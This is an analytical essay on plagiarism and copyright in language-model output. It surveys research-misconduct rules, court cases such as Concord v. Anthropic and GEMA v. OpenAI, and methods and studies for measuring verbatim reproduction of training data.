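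Reusing one's own published text is often called self-plagiarism, but US federal rules on research misconduct don't count it as plagiarism. When commenters on the revised rules asked for a clearer treatment of the term, the Department of Health and Human Services replied in *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) that the definition already refers to "another person's" words. Recycling can still infringe copyright, because authors often sign their rights over to a journal. Caltech's *clearing up the murky rules around self plagiarism* reports the project's view that recycling is broadly fair use in the United States, although foreign law may differ and a publishing contract may forbid it. According to COPE's *Text recycling in research writing*, the first publisher's contract is usually the one that matters.

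The exemption applies only to people reusing their own text. If a chatbot reproduces a paragraph from a biologist's 2015 paper while helping her write a new one, she is recycling, but a stranger given the same paragraph risks plagiarism. The chatbot often has no information about who is asking.

### Whether a model can plagiarize

The argument that plagiarism can be unintentional starts from definitions like COPE's, which don't mention intent. Reed, in *Why so many plagiarists are in denial about what they did wrong*, argues that plagiarism is less like theft, which requires intent, than like speeding, which a driver can do without meaning to. For Reed, who handled such cases as a university dean, intent should affect the penalty but not whether the act was plagiarism. He thinks most plagiarism is half-intentional, as when a student copies a sentence into his notes without quotation marks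 and later takes it for his own paraphrase.

In *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, Mossel (2026) describes "automated plagiarism" as misattribution built into the way models generate text, whatever the researcher using them intends. Because a model has no record of its sources, it may invent references when a user asks for them. Mossel writes that models usually don't claim a discovery but report that they found no earlier source, and the user then announces the result as new. He accepts that the charge doesn't apply when a model credits its sources correctly.

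This argument is most convincing for verbatim text, because researchers have extracted plenty of it from models. Mossel expects models to repeat ideas in the same way. Because so many scientists use them, he concludes that much recent literature probably contains automated plagiarism, though he doesn't measure how much. *The Robots are Here* (2023), a report on AI in computing education, counts an exact copy of someone's work as plagiarism, but doesn't treat text merely based on training data as plagiarism of the original authors.

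The case against blaming a language model starts from responsibility. Even an offense that requires no intent, such as speeding, requires a driver who can be held responsible. COPE says that AI tools can't be authors because they can't take responsibility for the work. *AI as artist* (2025) argues that current systems can't be the moral authors of creative works either, because they lack intentions grounded in values. That article is about who deserves credit, but it seems odd to blame a system for a text it can't earn credit for.

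Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Provenance Problem*, reach a similar conclusion about blame but argue that someone may still be wronged. They imagine scholars who use a chatbot to draft a paragraph that closely follows an obscure 1975 paper by one Smith. The scholars have never heard of Smith, so they have not committed conventional plagiarism, and blaming the model would make no sense. Yet Smith loses credit for her ideas. Something similar can happen when a colleague passes on an idea and has forgotten where he read it, but he can then bear some of the blame. Earp and colleagues argue that when a model passes on the idea, no one bears that share of the blame.

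They also admit that a model might arrive at Smith's argument by chance, and then it is unclear whether she was wronged. This doubt mostly disappears when a whole paragraph matches word for word. Such a match is also much easier to find, since anyone can search for a distinctive sentence. The scholars are therefore more plausibly innocent when only the ideas match than when the wording does too.

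Most of the disagreement goes away if "plagiarized" describes a text and "plagiarist" describes a person. A chatbot's answer can contain another writer's sentences without credit, and a user who asked for something new will be misled about where they came from. That alone doesn't make the chatbot guilty of anything. A person who then publishes the answer under her own name is claiming to have written it, and she can be held responsible for that claim.

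### The duty of whoever publishes the text

Publishers' policies put the responsibility on the human author. COPE's February 2023 statement, quoted in Oklahoma State University's *publisher policies*, makes authors fully responsible for their manuscripts, including the parts an AI tool produced. Under *Use of AI by Authors*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), authors should be able to assert that their work contains no plagiarism.

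Both bodies also require authors to disclose their use of AI, but disclosure doesn't make up for a missing citation. Earp and colleagues distinguish the credit an author wrongly gains from the credit the original writer loses. A note that ChatGPT drafted a section addresses the author's undeserved credit but doesn't give Smith any. JMIR's policy has the same limitation where it defines "AI plagiarism" as taking credit for statements that an AI generated. An author could comply by crediting the chatbot without mentioning the person whose sentence it copied.

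In January 2026 the New York Times published Alex Preston's review of the novel *Watching Over Her*. A reader later noticed similarities to Christobel Kent's review in the Guardian, and Preston admitted that he had used an AI tool on his draft and missed the Guardian material it added. Graphic Online's *New York Times drops freelance journalist who used AI*, a reprint of the Guardian's report, compares the two texts. Kent's "song of love to a country of contradictions" became "a love song to a country of contradictions" in Preston's review, and her circuses that "spring up on wasteland" became circuses that "rise on wasteland". The longest run of words shared by the closing passages is six, so a filter that looks for long exact matches would have missed the copying.

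The Times added an editors' note with a link to Kent's review and stopped working with Preston. The paper called reliance on AI and the inclusion of another writer's unattributed work "a serious violation" of its standards for both staff and freelancers, according to TheWrap's *New York Times Cuts Ties With Book Review Writer Over AI Use*. Preston said he had failed to catch the overlap, and nobody appears to have accused him of copying deliberately.

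The Decoder's *The New York Times drops freelancer whose AI tool copied* says the tool found Kent's review online. That is plausible because her review was only about five months old and may well have been too recent to be in the model's training data. If so, the tool copied from a retrieved page rather than regurgitating training data, though Preston's duty to his readers was the same in either case. Earp and colleagues think better design or a more careful user could correct a missing citation for retrieved text, and they see memorized text as the harder problem.

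American research rules leave more room for mistakes. Even when copying fits the federal definition of plagiarism, it counts as misconduct under the current federal regulations in the eCFR only if the researcher departed significantly from accepted practice and acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Bloomberg Law's *HHS Federal Rule Change Clarifies Research Misconduct Proceedings* quotes the new definition of recklessness as "indifference to a known risk" of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Honest error is not misconduct. The Office of Research Integrity's *Honest Error* (2025) recommends that universities check, among other things, whether the problem occurred once or is part of a pattern, and whether the researcher took reasonable steps to ensure accuracy.

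The guidance doesn't cover chatbots, but its tests are easy to apply to them. Scientists now widely know that models can reproduce other people's sentences, so one who pastes in pages of model output without checking will struggle to call any copying an honest error. Earp and colleagues suggest running AI-drafted text through plagiarism software and searching the literature for similar work. A scientist who did both and still missed one copied sentence would have a good defence against a misconduct charge, though she would still owe the original author a correction.

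## Whose purpose counts when a chatbot supplies the words

A critic who copies 40 words of a modern novel into a review can normally defend the copying. If she gets the words from a chatbot, there is also an earlier copy, in the answer on her screen, and the company that runs the chatbot (the provider) isn't writing a review. One way to justify that earlier copy is to let the provider rely on her reasons. The argument has four premises:

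1. the user asked for the passage;
2. the user has a lawful purpose for it;
3. the provider may rely on that purpose;
4. the amount supplied fits the purpose.

The user's purpose matters when a chatbot supplies the full lyrics of a current song or 40 words for a critic to quote. It doesn't matter for the Gettysburg Address, which anyone may copy. It also can't excuse a paragraph from somebody's novel in a supposedly new story, because the user never asked for copied text.

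### Request, purpose and amount

The conversation usually shows whether the user asked for a work's text, but a user can ask about a work without asking for its text. A guitarist who asks for a song's chords may also get the complete lyrics, whether or not he wanted them.

A user's purpose is hard to establish. People who look up lyrics seldom explain why, and a singer learning a song types the same question as a trader who plans to print the words on T-shirts. Those who do give a reason may be lying or may change their minds. Judges assess a use after it has happened, while a provider has to answer before the user has done anything with the text.

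Even if a user is honest and has an unobjectionable purpose, the provider may not be entitled to supply the text. Wanting to read a novel is lawful, but a bookseller can't print his own copies for people who want to read it. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether the provider may rely on the user's purpose.

A critic may need only two lines of a song to make her point, but a chatbot may print all 32. Even when each user gets only what she needs, the provider can reproduce much more in total. A 100,000-word novel contains 2,500 passages of 40 words, so 2,500 critics could each make a modest request and together receive the whole book. Google avoided this with its book snippets by permanently blocking part of every book. American judges also consider the effect of widespread copying when they assess market harm, and a popular chatbot can copy that widely by itself.

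### The copy shops

In the 1990s, two American courts ruled on businesses that copied texts for customers who had good reasons to want them. The first case, *Basic Books v. Kinko's* (1991), involved a chain of copy shops that had photocopied excerpts, some more than a hundred pages long, from twelve books. Kinko's bound them into reading packets that professors had assigned and sold them to students at New York universities. It argued that the use was educational. The judge agreed that the students' use was educational, but Kinko's had made the copies, and its own use was commercial. She ruled for the publishers and awarded them $510,000.

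In *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services* (1996), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled eight to five against a copy shop in Ann Arbor. Professors had chosen the readings, and the shop copied up to 30 percent of a book for their course packets. The majority would not let the shop "stand in the shoes" of its customers, so it did not need to decide whether the students could lawfully have made the same copies themselves. Publishers already sold licences for such packets and other shops paid for them, so the court could easily count the lost fees as market harm.

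The dissenting judges thought this made little sense. They reasoned that if a student may copy a chapter herself, she may pay somebody with a better machine to do it for her. The shop charged the same price per page whatever was on it, so it earned nothing extra from the publishers' writing.

A chatbot provider is in some ways worse placed than the copy shop. The Ann Arbor professors brought the originals with them, whereas a provider picks the training data and runs the model that memorized it. Song publishers can also point to a licensing market. Both decisions imply that a court should judge the provider by the provider's own use, but the excerpts in those cases ran to dozens of pages. Neither decision implies that supplying 40 words infringes copyright, and a short excerpt might not infringe even when judged by the provider's own use.

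Canadian courts have been more willing to consider the customer's purpose. In *CCH v. Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004), a Toronto law library had photocopied judgments and articles at lawyers' request. The Supreme Court of Canada treated the copying as part of the lawyers' research and ruled for the library. In *Alberta v. Access Copyright* (2012), it similarly let schoolteachers rely on their pupils' purpose, but warned about copiers who use a customer's purpose to conceal a separate one of their own. The law library was nonprofit and had a written policy limiting what it would copy, so a company that sells chatbot subscriptions might not get the same treatment.

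The closest European parallel is the case of VCAST, a British company that recorded Italian television programmes on customers' orders and stored them online. The customers could lawfully have taped the programmes at home for private use, but the CJEU held in 2017 that VCAST couldn't rely on that right, because it gave customers access to the programmes as well as recording them. A provider whose model reproduces a memorized song likewise both copies the song and gives the user access to it.

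### Who makes the copy

In the copy-shop cases, employees ran the machines, so the judges had no reason to ask who had made the copies. The answer is less obvious when the system is automated. American courts hold a company directly liable only for "volitional conduct", which roughly means that the company itself, and not just its customer, caused the copy. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), a cable company let subscribers record programmes on its servers. The Second Circuit held that the subscriber who pressed the button made the recording, and contrasted this with a customer asking a copy-shop employee, who then decides to run the machine. The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal judges in California, took a similar view of a satellite company's recorder in *Fox v. Dish* (2013).

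If the user makes the copy, a court will examine her purpose, not the provider's. The provider can then be liable only for secondary infringement, either by knowingly helping her or by profiting from infringement it could have stopped. If her use is lawful, the provider is not liable for it. Sony won its 1984 Supreme Court case over video recorders this way, because most owners taped programmes to watch later, which the Court considered fair use. If the provider makes the copy, the copy-shop cases apply and the provider needs its own justification.

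The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a civil liberties group, compares Claude to the video recorder in a brief supporting Claude's developer, Anthropic. It objects that the song publishers suing Anthropic overlook "the millions of users choosing and pushing those buttons". The comparison is reasonable for the brief's examples, which are artists who use AI to make new work. It is much weaker for verbatim lyrics, because Sony didn't sell recorders with films already on the tape. The cable company did supply the programmes its subscribers recorded, but it had paid for the right to transmit them.

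### *Concord v. Anthropic*

The same question is now before Judge Eumi Lee in California. The music publishers Concord, Universal and ABKCO sued Anthropic in October 2023 over song lyrics that Claude had learned and reproduced. Early in the case, Anthropic answered that the publishers were themselves responsible for the copying, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic trained its AI to rip off copyrighted lyrics, music publishers allege*. In January 2025, Anthropic agreed to maintain guardrails to stop Claude from reproducing the lyrics. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude chatbot can no longer quote your favorite songs* describes how this affected users who wanted to quote lyrics.

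In March 2025 Lee dismissed the publishers' claims that Anthropic was also liable for secondary infringement, but let them amend those claims. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Nixes Most of Music Publishers' AI Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that the publishers had failed to show that any user had infringed or that Anthropic knew of it. In October Lee allowed the amended claims to proceed. The publishers now alleged that the guardrails notified Anthropic whenever a user asked for their lyrics, and Lee accepted that this would amount to knowledge. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic must face music publishers' copyright claims after Judge denies dismissal motion* adds that she found it plausible that Anthropic profits each time. A judge assumes at this stage that the allegations are true, so Lee had not found that any of this happened.

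In March 2026 the publishers asked Lee for summary judgment, a ruling without trial available only when nobody disputes the facts that matter. Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) covers 499 songs and sorts Claude's output into three groups: lyrics users requested directly, lyrics produced in response to other prompts, and "new" lyrics based on the songs. The publishers state that when their investigators asked for lyrics directly, Claude produced exact or nearly exact copies for all 499 songs. They also cite dozens of indirect requests that led to copying.

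Investigators' prompts provide little evidence about ordinary use, but the publishers also rely on Anthropic's own records. Music Business Worldwide's *UMG, Concord, and ABKCO file new motion* (2026) lists the prompts that they say led Claude to reproduce lyrics for users. Some people had asked for translations or chords, others for help with homework, articles to attract search traffic, or a new song on a given subject. The publishers claim that Claude often gave lyrics to people who hadn't asked for them. If the records confirm this, the first premise of the argument from the user's request is false for much of the copying.

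The publishers argue that Anthropic trained Claude on lyrics so that it could supply them on demand. They point to a set of Anthropic's post-training data, published online, in which human reviewers compared pairs of answers. The publishers say that when a prompt asked for the lyrics to one of their songs, the reviewers chose the accurate version over the inaccurate one. If this is right, it is awkward for Anthropic, which wants to attribute the output to its users. But reviewers would prefer a correct answer to a garbled one on almost any factual question, so the choices may only show that nobody was thinking about copyright.

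The publishers argue that reproducing lyrics in Claude's output, "whether or not requested by a user", is plain infringement with no fair use defence. They cite *Harper & Row*, where 300 quoted words were too many. This argument is persuasive for the complete lyrics of a song, but it would be far too broad as a rule for all verbatim output, since fair use can cover even a whole document, as it probably did for the technical standards in *UpCodes*. The publishers also quote the Supreme Court's instruction in *Warhol* to consider "what the user does with the original work". The Court meant "user" as anyone using somebody else's work, which in a chatbot conversation could include Anthropic as well as its customer.

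To show that Anthropic made the copies, the publishers rely on *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), a Ninth Circuit case about photographs on a property website. Under that decision, a company acts volitionally if it selects the material or sets the copying in motion. The publishers say Anthropic chose the training data and ran the servers. They add that if Anthropic were not responsible for the copies, the law would punish users for "infringements they never requested and could not control". This is their best argument about the user who wanted a new song, but it doesn't apply to the user who typed a song's title and asked for the words.

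Anthropic replied in April 2026 with its own request for summary judgment. According to *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), from PayAuthors, a site that tracks AI copyright cases, Anthropic argued that the person who prompts Claude is the direct infringer and that the publishers' own agents had prompted many of the disputed outputs. It also noted that the publishers had dropped their secondary infringement claims the night before. If Lee accepts that users make the copies, the suit may have no remaining claim that would make Anthropic liable for them.

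The publishers had anticipated the point about agents. They cite decisions holding that a company is liable when it supplies an infringing copy to a copyright owner's investigator. Copyright would be hard to enforce otherwise. The investigators' prompts are good evidence that Claude would output the lyrics, but they are nearly worthless for estimating how many licensed sales Claude has replaced.

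Both sides cite Claude's guardrails as evidence. In August the publishers argued that the guardrails show Anthropic controls Claude's output and therefore acts volitionally, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026). Anthropic replied in September that training and output are separate uses, and that it can't have trained Claude to reproduce lyrics if it built guardrails to prevent that, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026). It also cites an expert who found the current guardrails "extremely effective". The publishers say the guardrails came late and still let through songs such as "White Christmas". If filtering proves control, a provider that tries to prevent copying makes itself easier to sue for any copying it fails to block. A judge could avoid that result by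 basing volition on the choice of training data.

Anthropic's main defence concerns training and newly written lyrics. Complete Music Update's *Universal Music has shot itself in the foot over AI fair use* (2026) quotes the company's view that fair use "is anchored on the problem of substitution, not competition". On this view, a new AI-written song may compete with existing songs without replacing any particular one. But the same distinction counts against verbatim output, because services such as LyricFind and Musixmatch pay publishers for the right to display lyrics, and a chatbot that displays the same lyrics substitutes directly for those services.

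Lee heard the motions on October 21, 2026. A lawyer for the publishers told her that Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for synthetic lyrics in six months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026), though these were for new songs rather than copies. Law360 reported in *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* that she seemed open to treating "mash-up" lyrics as possible fair use and wondered aloud how to "slice and dice" the case. At a second hearing on October 30, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

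Her frustration is understandable, because the categories need different answers. A user's purpose might conceivably excuse lyrics he requested, but not lyrics the chatbot supplied without being asked. A mash-up may alter the originals enough to raise a different question. Lee does not appear to have ruled yet.

The same publishers have a second suit against Anthropic, also before Lee, over more than 20,000 songs and the alleged downloading of lyrics from pirate libraries. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked her to dismiss the claim about Claude's output because the complaint contained no example of an infringing answer. On November 4, 2026, she dismissed claims against Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint, according to Law360's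 *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. That decision does not affect the 499 songs in the first suit.

### Verbatim output in other American cases

Two California rulings from June 2025, better known for their treatment of training, also discuss what models output. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* notes that the authors had not alleged that Claude gave users any infringing text. Had Anthropic supplied exact copies to the public, Alsup wrote, "this would be a different case". Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta but observed that market harm would be easier to find if a model could regurgitate the books. The evidence before him was that Meta's Llama models would produce no more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books.

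Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*, wrote *Sandman Slim*, a novel that Llama 3.1 70B failed to reproduce when Lemley and Cooper tested it. The model did reproduce the first *Harry Potter* book, so a lawsuit over that book would have given the judge very different evidence. Neither Judge Chhabria in *Kadrey* nor Judge Alsup in *Bartz v. Anthropic* had to decide who is responsible for a verbatim answer or whether a user's request could justify one.

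The New York Times filed its complaint in *The New York Times v. OpenAI* in December 2023, with a hundred examples in which GPT-4 was given the opening of a Times article and continued it nearly word for word. OpenAI answered that the newspaper had exploited a rare bug and broken the terms of use to get these results. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let the Times proceed with its claim that OpenAI contributed to infringement by users.

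The examples are strong evidence that the model had memorized the articles. They show much less about readers, since someone who can paste in the first paragraphs of an article probably has access to the rest. The newspaper made the copies to prove a point in court, so they can't show whether an ordinary user's purpose would have justified them.

### The Munich rulings

In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, decided in November 2025 and now under appeal, the Munich Regional Court held OpenAI rather than the user responsible for song lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters, had sued over the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT supplied in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that whoever writes the prompt should be responsible for the output. The court disagreed because OpenAI had selected the training data and was responsible for the design of its models,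 and because the models determined what the answers contained.

The Munich court stressed that the prompts were simple, which suggests that a user who typed in half the song or tricked the chatbot might bear more of the responsibility. Simple prompts counted against OpenAI because more of the answer comes from the model when the user contributes less. Under the argument from the user's request, they ought to have helped OpenAI, since a plain request for a named song is the clearest sign that the user wanted the text.

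No copyright exception covered the answers. The quotation exception would have been a poor fit anyway, because an answer consisting only of lyrics contains none of the quoter's own reflections. A user might later have written an essay about the song, but the provider had copied the words before any essay existed.

GEMA won another case in July 2026, against the music generator Suno. World IP Review's *Music rightsholders win key victory against Suno AI in Germany* reports that the court found that Suno had copied hits such as Boney M.'s "Daddy Cool" and Alphaville's "Big in Japan". Suno offers its customers newly generated songs, so its case is less relevant to quotation than the ChatGPT case.

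The Munich court also held in the OpenAI case that the model itself contained copies of the lyrics, since simple prompts could make it reproduce them. A week earlier, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London had decided that an image generator's weights were not an "infringing copy" under British law, because they neither stored nor reproduced the photographs used in training. The two judgments conflict less than they seem to, since the German judges had evidence of memorization and the English judge was considering a model that, on the evidence, stored no images. Lemley and Cooper favour a functional test based on what people can get out of a model rather than on how the weights encode it. Under that test, Llama 3.1 70B could count as a copy of the first *Harry Potter* book but not of *Sandman Slim*. If weights can be copies, a provider may infringe before any user types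 a request, and no user's purpose could then justify the copy.

### Recognizable text and the need for the original

*Like Company v. Google* is the first generative AI case to reach the CJEU. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, sued over answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave between June 2023 and May 2024. In such cases, an advocate general first proposes a ruling, which the judges are free to reject. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, delivered on November 3, Szpunar (2026) finds nothing to suggest that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. The copying he considers took place when the chatbot retrieved the articles from the web, so it isn't regurgitation. He also applies a special right of press publishers rather than ordinary copyright.

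The Advocate General's reasoning could still influence cases about memorized text. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the publisher's right protects the way an article expresses the news, not the facts. Whether an answer infringes depends partly on how the chatbot obtained the article, for example by evading a paywall. It also depends on whether the answer reuses the article's wording so recognizably that the user no longer needs to read the original. If answers do this systematically, the provider also infringes the separate right to make the article available to the public.

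The user's reasons don't affect the result of this test. Somebody who wants the news for a school project and somebody who is avoiding a subscription get the same answer from the chatbot, and either may no longer need the article. The test would weigh against reproducing complete song lyrics, because the user has nothing left to look up. It would favor the critic's 40-word quotation, which is recognizable but doesn't replace reading the novel.

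Szpunar would hold the provider liable when such copying is inherent in its business model, or when it has failed to take adequate measures that credibly and effectively counter the copying. Guardrails help the provider under this approach, but the publishers in California want to use them as proof of control. A company that operates in both the EU and California could therefore see the same filter help its defence in one court and hurt it in the other. If the CJEU follows Szpunar, providers will have a reason to document how well their measures work. However, a filter that blocks every quotation might also satisfy him, and providers would then have little incentive to allow the critic's request.

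### A defence of the provider's own

A provider that can't rely on the user's purpose may still have a purpose of its own that a court would accept. In *Authors Guild v. Google*, the judges considered how little of each book the search showed and what it did for readers in general, not why any particular reader had searched. A provider could similarly defend short excerpts as a way to find a half-remembered passage or check its wording. This defense would cover the critic's 40 words far better than a whole song's lyrics, because people who ask for lyrics usually want only the words. The provider would also need limits that hold across conversations, like Google's permanently blocked snippets, because a determined user could otherwise collect a novel 40 words at a time.

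European law has no equally open-ended defence, so the chatbot's answer would have to qualify as a quotation itself. If the critic asks how a novel's opening establishes an unreliable narrator, and the chatbot quotes two sentences, names the author and explains how they work, the quoted words illustrate an assertion, as the CJEU requires. But in *Pelham* the court also required an intention to enter into dialogue with the work. The provider doesn't know that the conversation is taking place, and few judges would attribute such an intention to software. In its 2026 ruling on pastiche, the court required only that the dialogue be recognizable, and if it extended that approach to quotation, the answer might qualify. The same two sentences returned with no comment would still be hard to defend as a quotation, even if the critic was about to write a page about them.

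## Copying that nobody asked for, and how it is detected

Copyright owners who suspect a chatbot of copying can ask it for their own works and compare its output with the originals. A user who asked for a new story has no original to compare it with, so she needs software that searches large collections of text for the story's wording. The results depend on how the software defines a match, and the same sentence can count as entirely copied under one common definition and entirely original under another.

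### Five measures of one sentence

Suppose a published novel contains this sentence:

> The widow kept his letters in a biscuit tin under the loose kitchen floorboard.

A chatbot, asked for a new story, writes:

> The widow kept his money in a biscuit tin under the loose kitchen floorboard.

Both sentences have 14 words, and only the fifth differs. In the table, the novel is the reference, and the assumption is that no other text in the corpus (the collection being searched) shares five consecutive words with the chatbot's sentence.

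| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Longest common substring | The longest unbroken run of text found in both | 9 words, or 53 characters with the space before them and the full stop |
| ROUGE-L | The longest series of words found in both in the same order, gaps allowed, divided by the length of the reference | 13/14 = 0.93 |
| Extraction ratio | The share of test passages whose ROUGE-L exceeds a threshold | This passage counts at 0.5 and 0.8, but not at 0.95 |
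| n-gram overlap | The share of the output's runs of *n* consecutive words that occur in the corpus | 5/10 = 50% for *n* = 5; 0/4 = 0% for *n* = 11 |
| Creativity Index | The average of (1 − n-gram overlap) for *n* from 5 to 11 | 0.75 |

Changing one word breaks a common substring but barely affects ROUGE-L. That tolerance also means two long texts on the same subject can get a moderate ROUGE-L score from words like "the" and "of", which appear in the same order by chance.

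Extraction ratios depend heavily on the threshold. *ParaPO* (Chen and colleagues) counts a passage as extracted when its ROUGE-L score exceeds 0.5. *CopyBench* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024), an earlier project with the same lead author, uses a threshold of 0.8. If a test had two passages, the widow's sentence and another that scored 0.6, the extraction ratio would be 100 percent under the *ParaPO* threshold and 50 percent under the *CopyBench* one.

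*ParaPO* measures copying in creative writing by the overlap of 11-word runs. The widow's sentence would score zero on this measure, although 13 of its 14 words come from the novel in the same order.

The Creativity Index combines several run lengths, which makes it less brittle, but there are two versions of it. The table uses the one in *ParaPO*:

$$\text{CI} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{n=5}^{11}\left(1 - o_n\right)$$

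Here *o*ₙ is the n-gram overlap, which falls from 5/10 through 4/9, 3/8, 2/7 and 1/6 to zero. The original version, from *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Lu, Sclar and colleagues, 2024), counts words instead of runs. It sums, over each minimum length *L*, the share of words that lie outside every matching run of at least *L* words. In the widow's sentence, 5 of the 14 words lie outside for *L* from 5 to 9, and all 14 do for 10 and 11. The average over the same seven lengths is 0.54 instead of 0.75. Neither version measures creativity in the everyday sense, since a string of random words would get a perfect score.

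### Searching a trillion words

ROUGE-L requires a reference text, so somebody must already suspect a source. The n-gram measures don't need one, but the software has to search the whole corpus for every run of words in the output. Listing all the corpus's runs in a table is impractical because, for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the five-token runs alone would fill 28 terabytes, and the tables grow rapidly with the length of the run.

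*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) solves this with a suffix array. A suffix is everything from a given position to the end of the text, and the array lists the starting positions of all suffixes in alphabetical order. In the paper's example, the string *aabaca*, the sorted suffixes are *a*, *aabaca*, *abaca*, *aca*, *baca* and *ca*, so the array is 5, 0, 1, 3, 2, 4, counting positions from zero. Sorting the suffixes puts all occurrences of a string next to each other. The first four suffixes begin with *a*, so *a* occurs four times.

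To find a phrase, the program looks at the middle of the sorted list, discards the half where the phrase can't be, and repeats. With 1.4 trillion tokens, it needs about 40 steps to reach one end of the block of matches. The phrase length isn't fixed in advance, so the same index works for five words or five hundred. The index uses seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for its place in the order. Liu and colleagues built one for 1.4 trillion tokens in about two days on a single large server, and it counts a phrase in less than 20 milliseconds on average. Their indexes cover 5 trillion tokens in total and can also retrieve the documents that contain a phrase, which helps trace where it came from.

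Lu and colleagues added a program, DJ Search, that finds the longest matches without checking every possible run of words. It extends a run word by word until the corpus has no match, then drops the first word and continues from the same place. This takes at most two look-ups per word, or 28 for the widow's sentence. DJ Search can also look for close paraphrases by comparing the meanings of individual words, which takes longer.

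A search can only find what is in the corpus. Most companies keep their training data secret, so outside researchers usually search the public web instead. They will miss anything a company licensed privately, and a page they do find may never have been in the training data.

### What chatbots copy in ordinary use

Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, studied how much chatbots copy when nobody is trying to make them. They collected 3,696 prompts for 15 ordinary tasks, including satires, film reviews, encyclopedia articles and tutorials on subjects such as changing a tire. They gave the prompts to eleven models from 2024: three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, three of Anthropic's Claude, three of Meta's Llama 3.1 and two of Google's Gemini 1.5.

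They then searched 10 terabytes of web text collected up to March 2022. They counted a run of text as reproduced if it was at least 50 characters long and matched the web text exactly, after deducting wording the model could have taken from the prompt. The *overlap rate* is the share of an answer's characters that fall within such runs. If the novel were online, the widow's sentence would have an overlap rate of 69 percent (53 of its 77 characters).

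Average overlap rates ranged from about 7 percent for the Gemini models to just over 15 percent for Claude 3 Opus. The task made more difference than the model. Encyclopedia articles averaged more than 27 percent, while half of the short stories written from Reddit prompts contained no match. Explanatory writing in general had three to ten times as much overlap as creative writing. The 15 percent average therefore overstates the risk for a user who wants an original story and understates it for one who wants an original explanation.

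Part of this overlap comes from memorization. When the researchers asked for news articles about real events, the overlap rate was almost twice as high for events before the models' training ended as for later ones. The models can't have memorized reports of the later events, so much of the overlap in those articles is presumably the stock language of news writing.

Long matches with online text were rare. Nearly every answer contained a match of 30 characters, about 2.5 percent contained one of 100, and roughly one in 10,000 contained one of 1,000. In the worst cases, nearly all of an answer was already online, often in pieces from several pages. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 consecutive characters of Wikipedia's article on black holes, and Claude 3 Haiku reproduced 1,024 characters of a configuration file for a web server. For six of the nine models, the longest match contained code.

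These figures mean little without a human comparison, because people repeat common phrases too. Aerni and colleagues collected stories, explanations and film reviews that people had posted online after the models' training ended. The median human text had an overlap rate of zero in all three groups, while the median for some models reached 7.5 percent. The human film reviews still averaged above 7 percent, because a few people copied nearly everything. The researchers checked the 135 reviews with at least 80 percent overlap and found that 122 were copied from other reviews.

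The controlled prompts were not unusually prone to copying. In 72,839 real conversations with somewhat older chatbots, the researchers found similar overlap rates.

The researchers also used a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) to tell the models to write text so original that nobody could find even a few words of it online. The Llama models' average overlap fell from around 16 percent to around 6 percent, and the GPT and Claude models' overlap fell by at least 3 percentage points. But the models still occasionally reproduced runs of 600 to 700 characters. The instruction mostly removed short matches, which do the least harm. To save money, the researchers left out the Reddit tasks and the reviews, so the experiment gives little evidence about the most common kind of story request.

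### Measurements against the full training data

Some developers have since published their complete training sets, so researchers can now search them. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested three models with published training data: Comma, its partly Danish successor DFM Decoder, and the larger OLMo 3 32B. The search index for OLMo 3 alone covers about 6 trillion tokens and takes up 52 terabytes. They counted outputs that shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with the training data. This is roughly 150 to 200 characters, a much stricter threshold than Aerni's.

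| Prompt | Outputs with a match of 50 tokens or more |
|---|---|
| Everyday sentences | 0.4–0.9% |
| Sentences resembling the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| Openings of actual training documents | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt | 1.9–41.4% |

OLMo 3 had the highest rate. The researchers inspected 100 of its matching outputs from the unprompted test, and 72 were code or programming exercises. All three models are base models, and the researchers warn that post-training could raise or lower these rates, so the rates don't carry over to chatbots.

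Each figure in the table is the chance that a single output contains a long match. When Barmina and colleagues generated ten outputs for each prompt, 3.3 to 7.2 percent of everyday sentences produced at least one long match. Someone who regenerates an answer until she likes it therefore runs a higher risk of copying than the single-output rate implies.

They also showed that a test with a fixed reference can miss much of the copying. When they gave a model the opening of a training document, it reproduced the next 50 tokens of that document in only 1.0 to 2.2 percent of cases. Most of the long matches came from other documents, so an extraction ratio calculated against the original document would have left them out.

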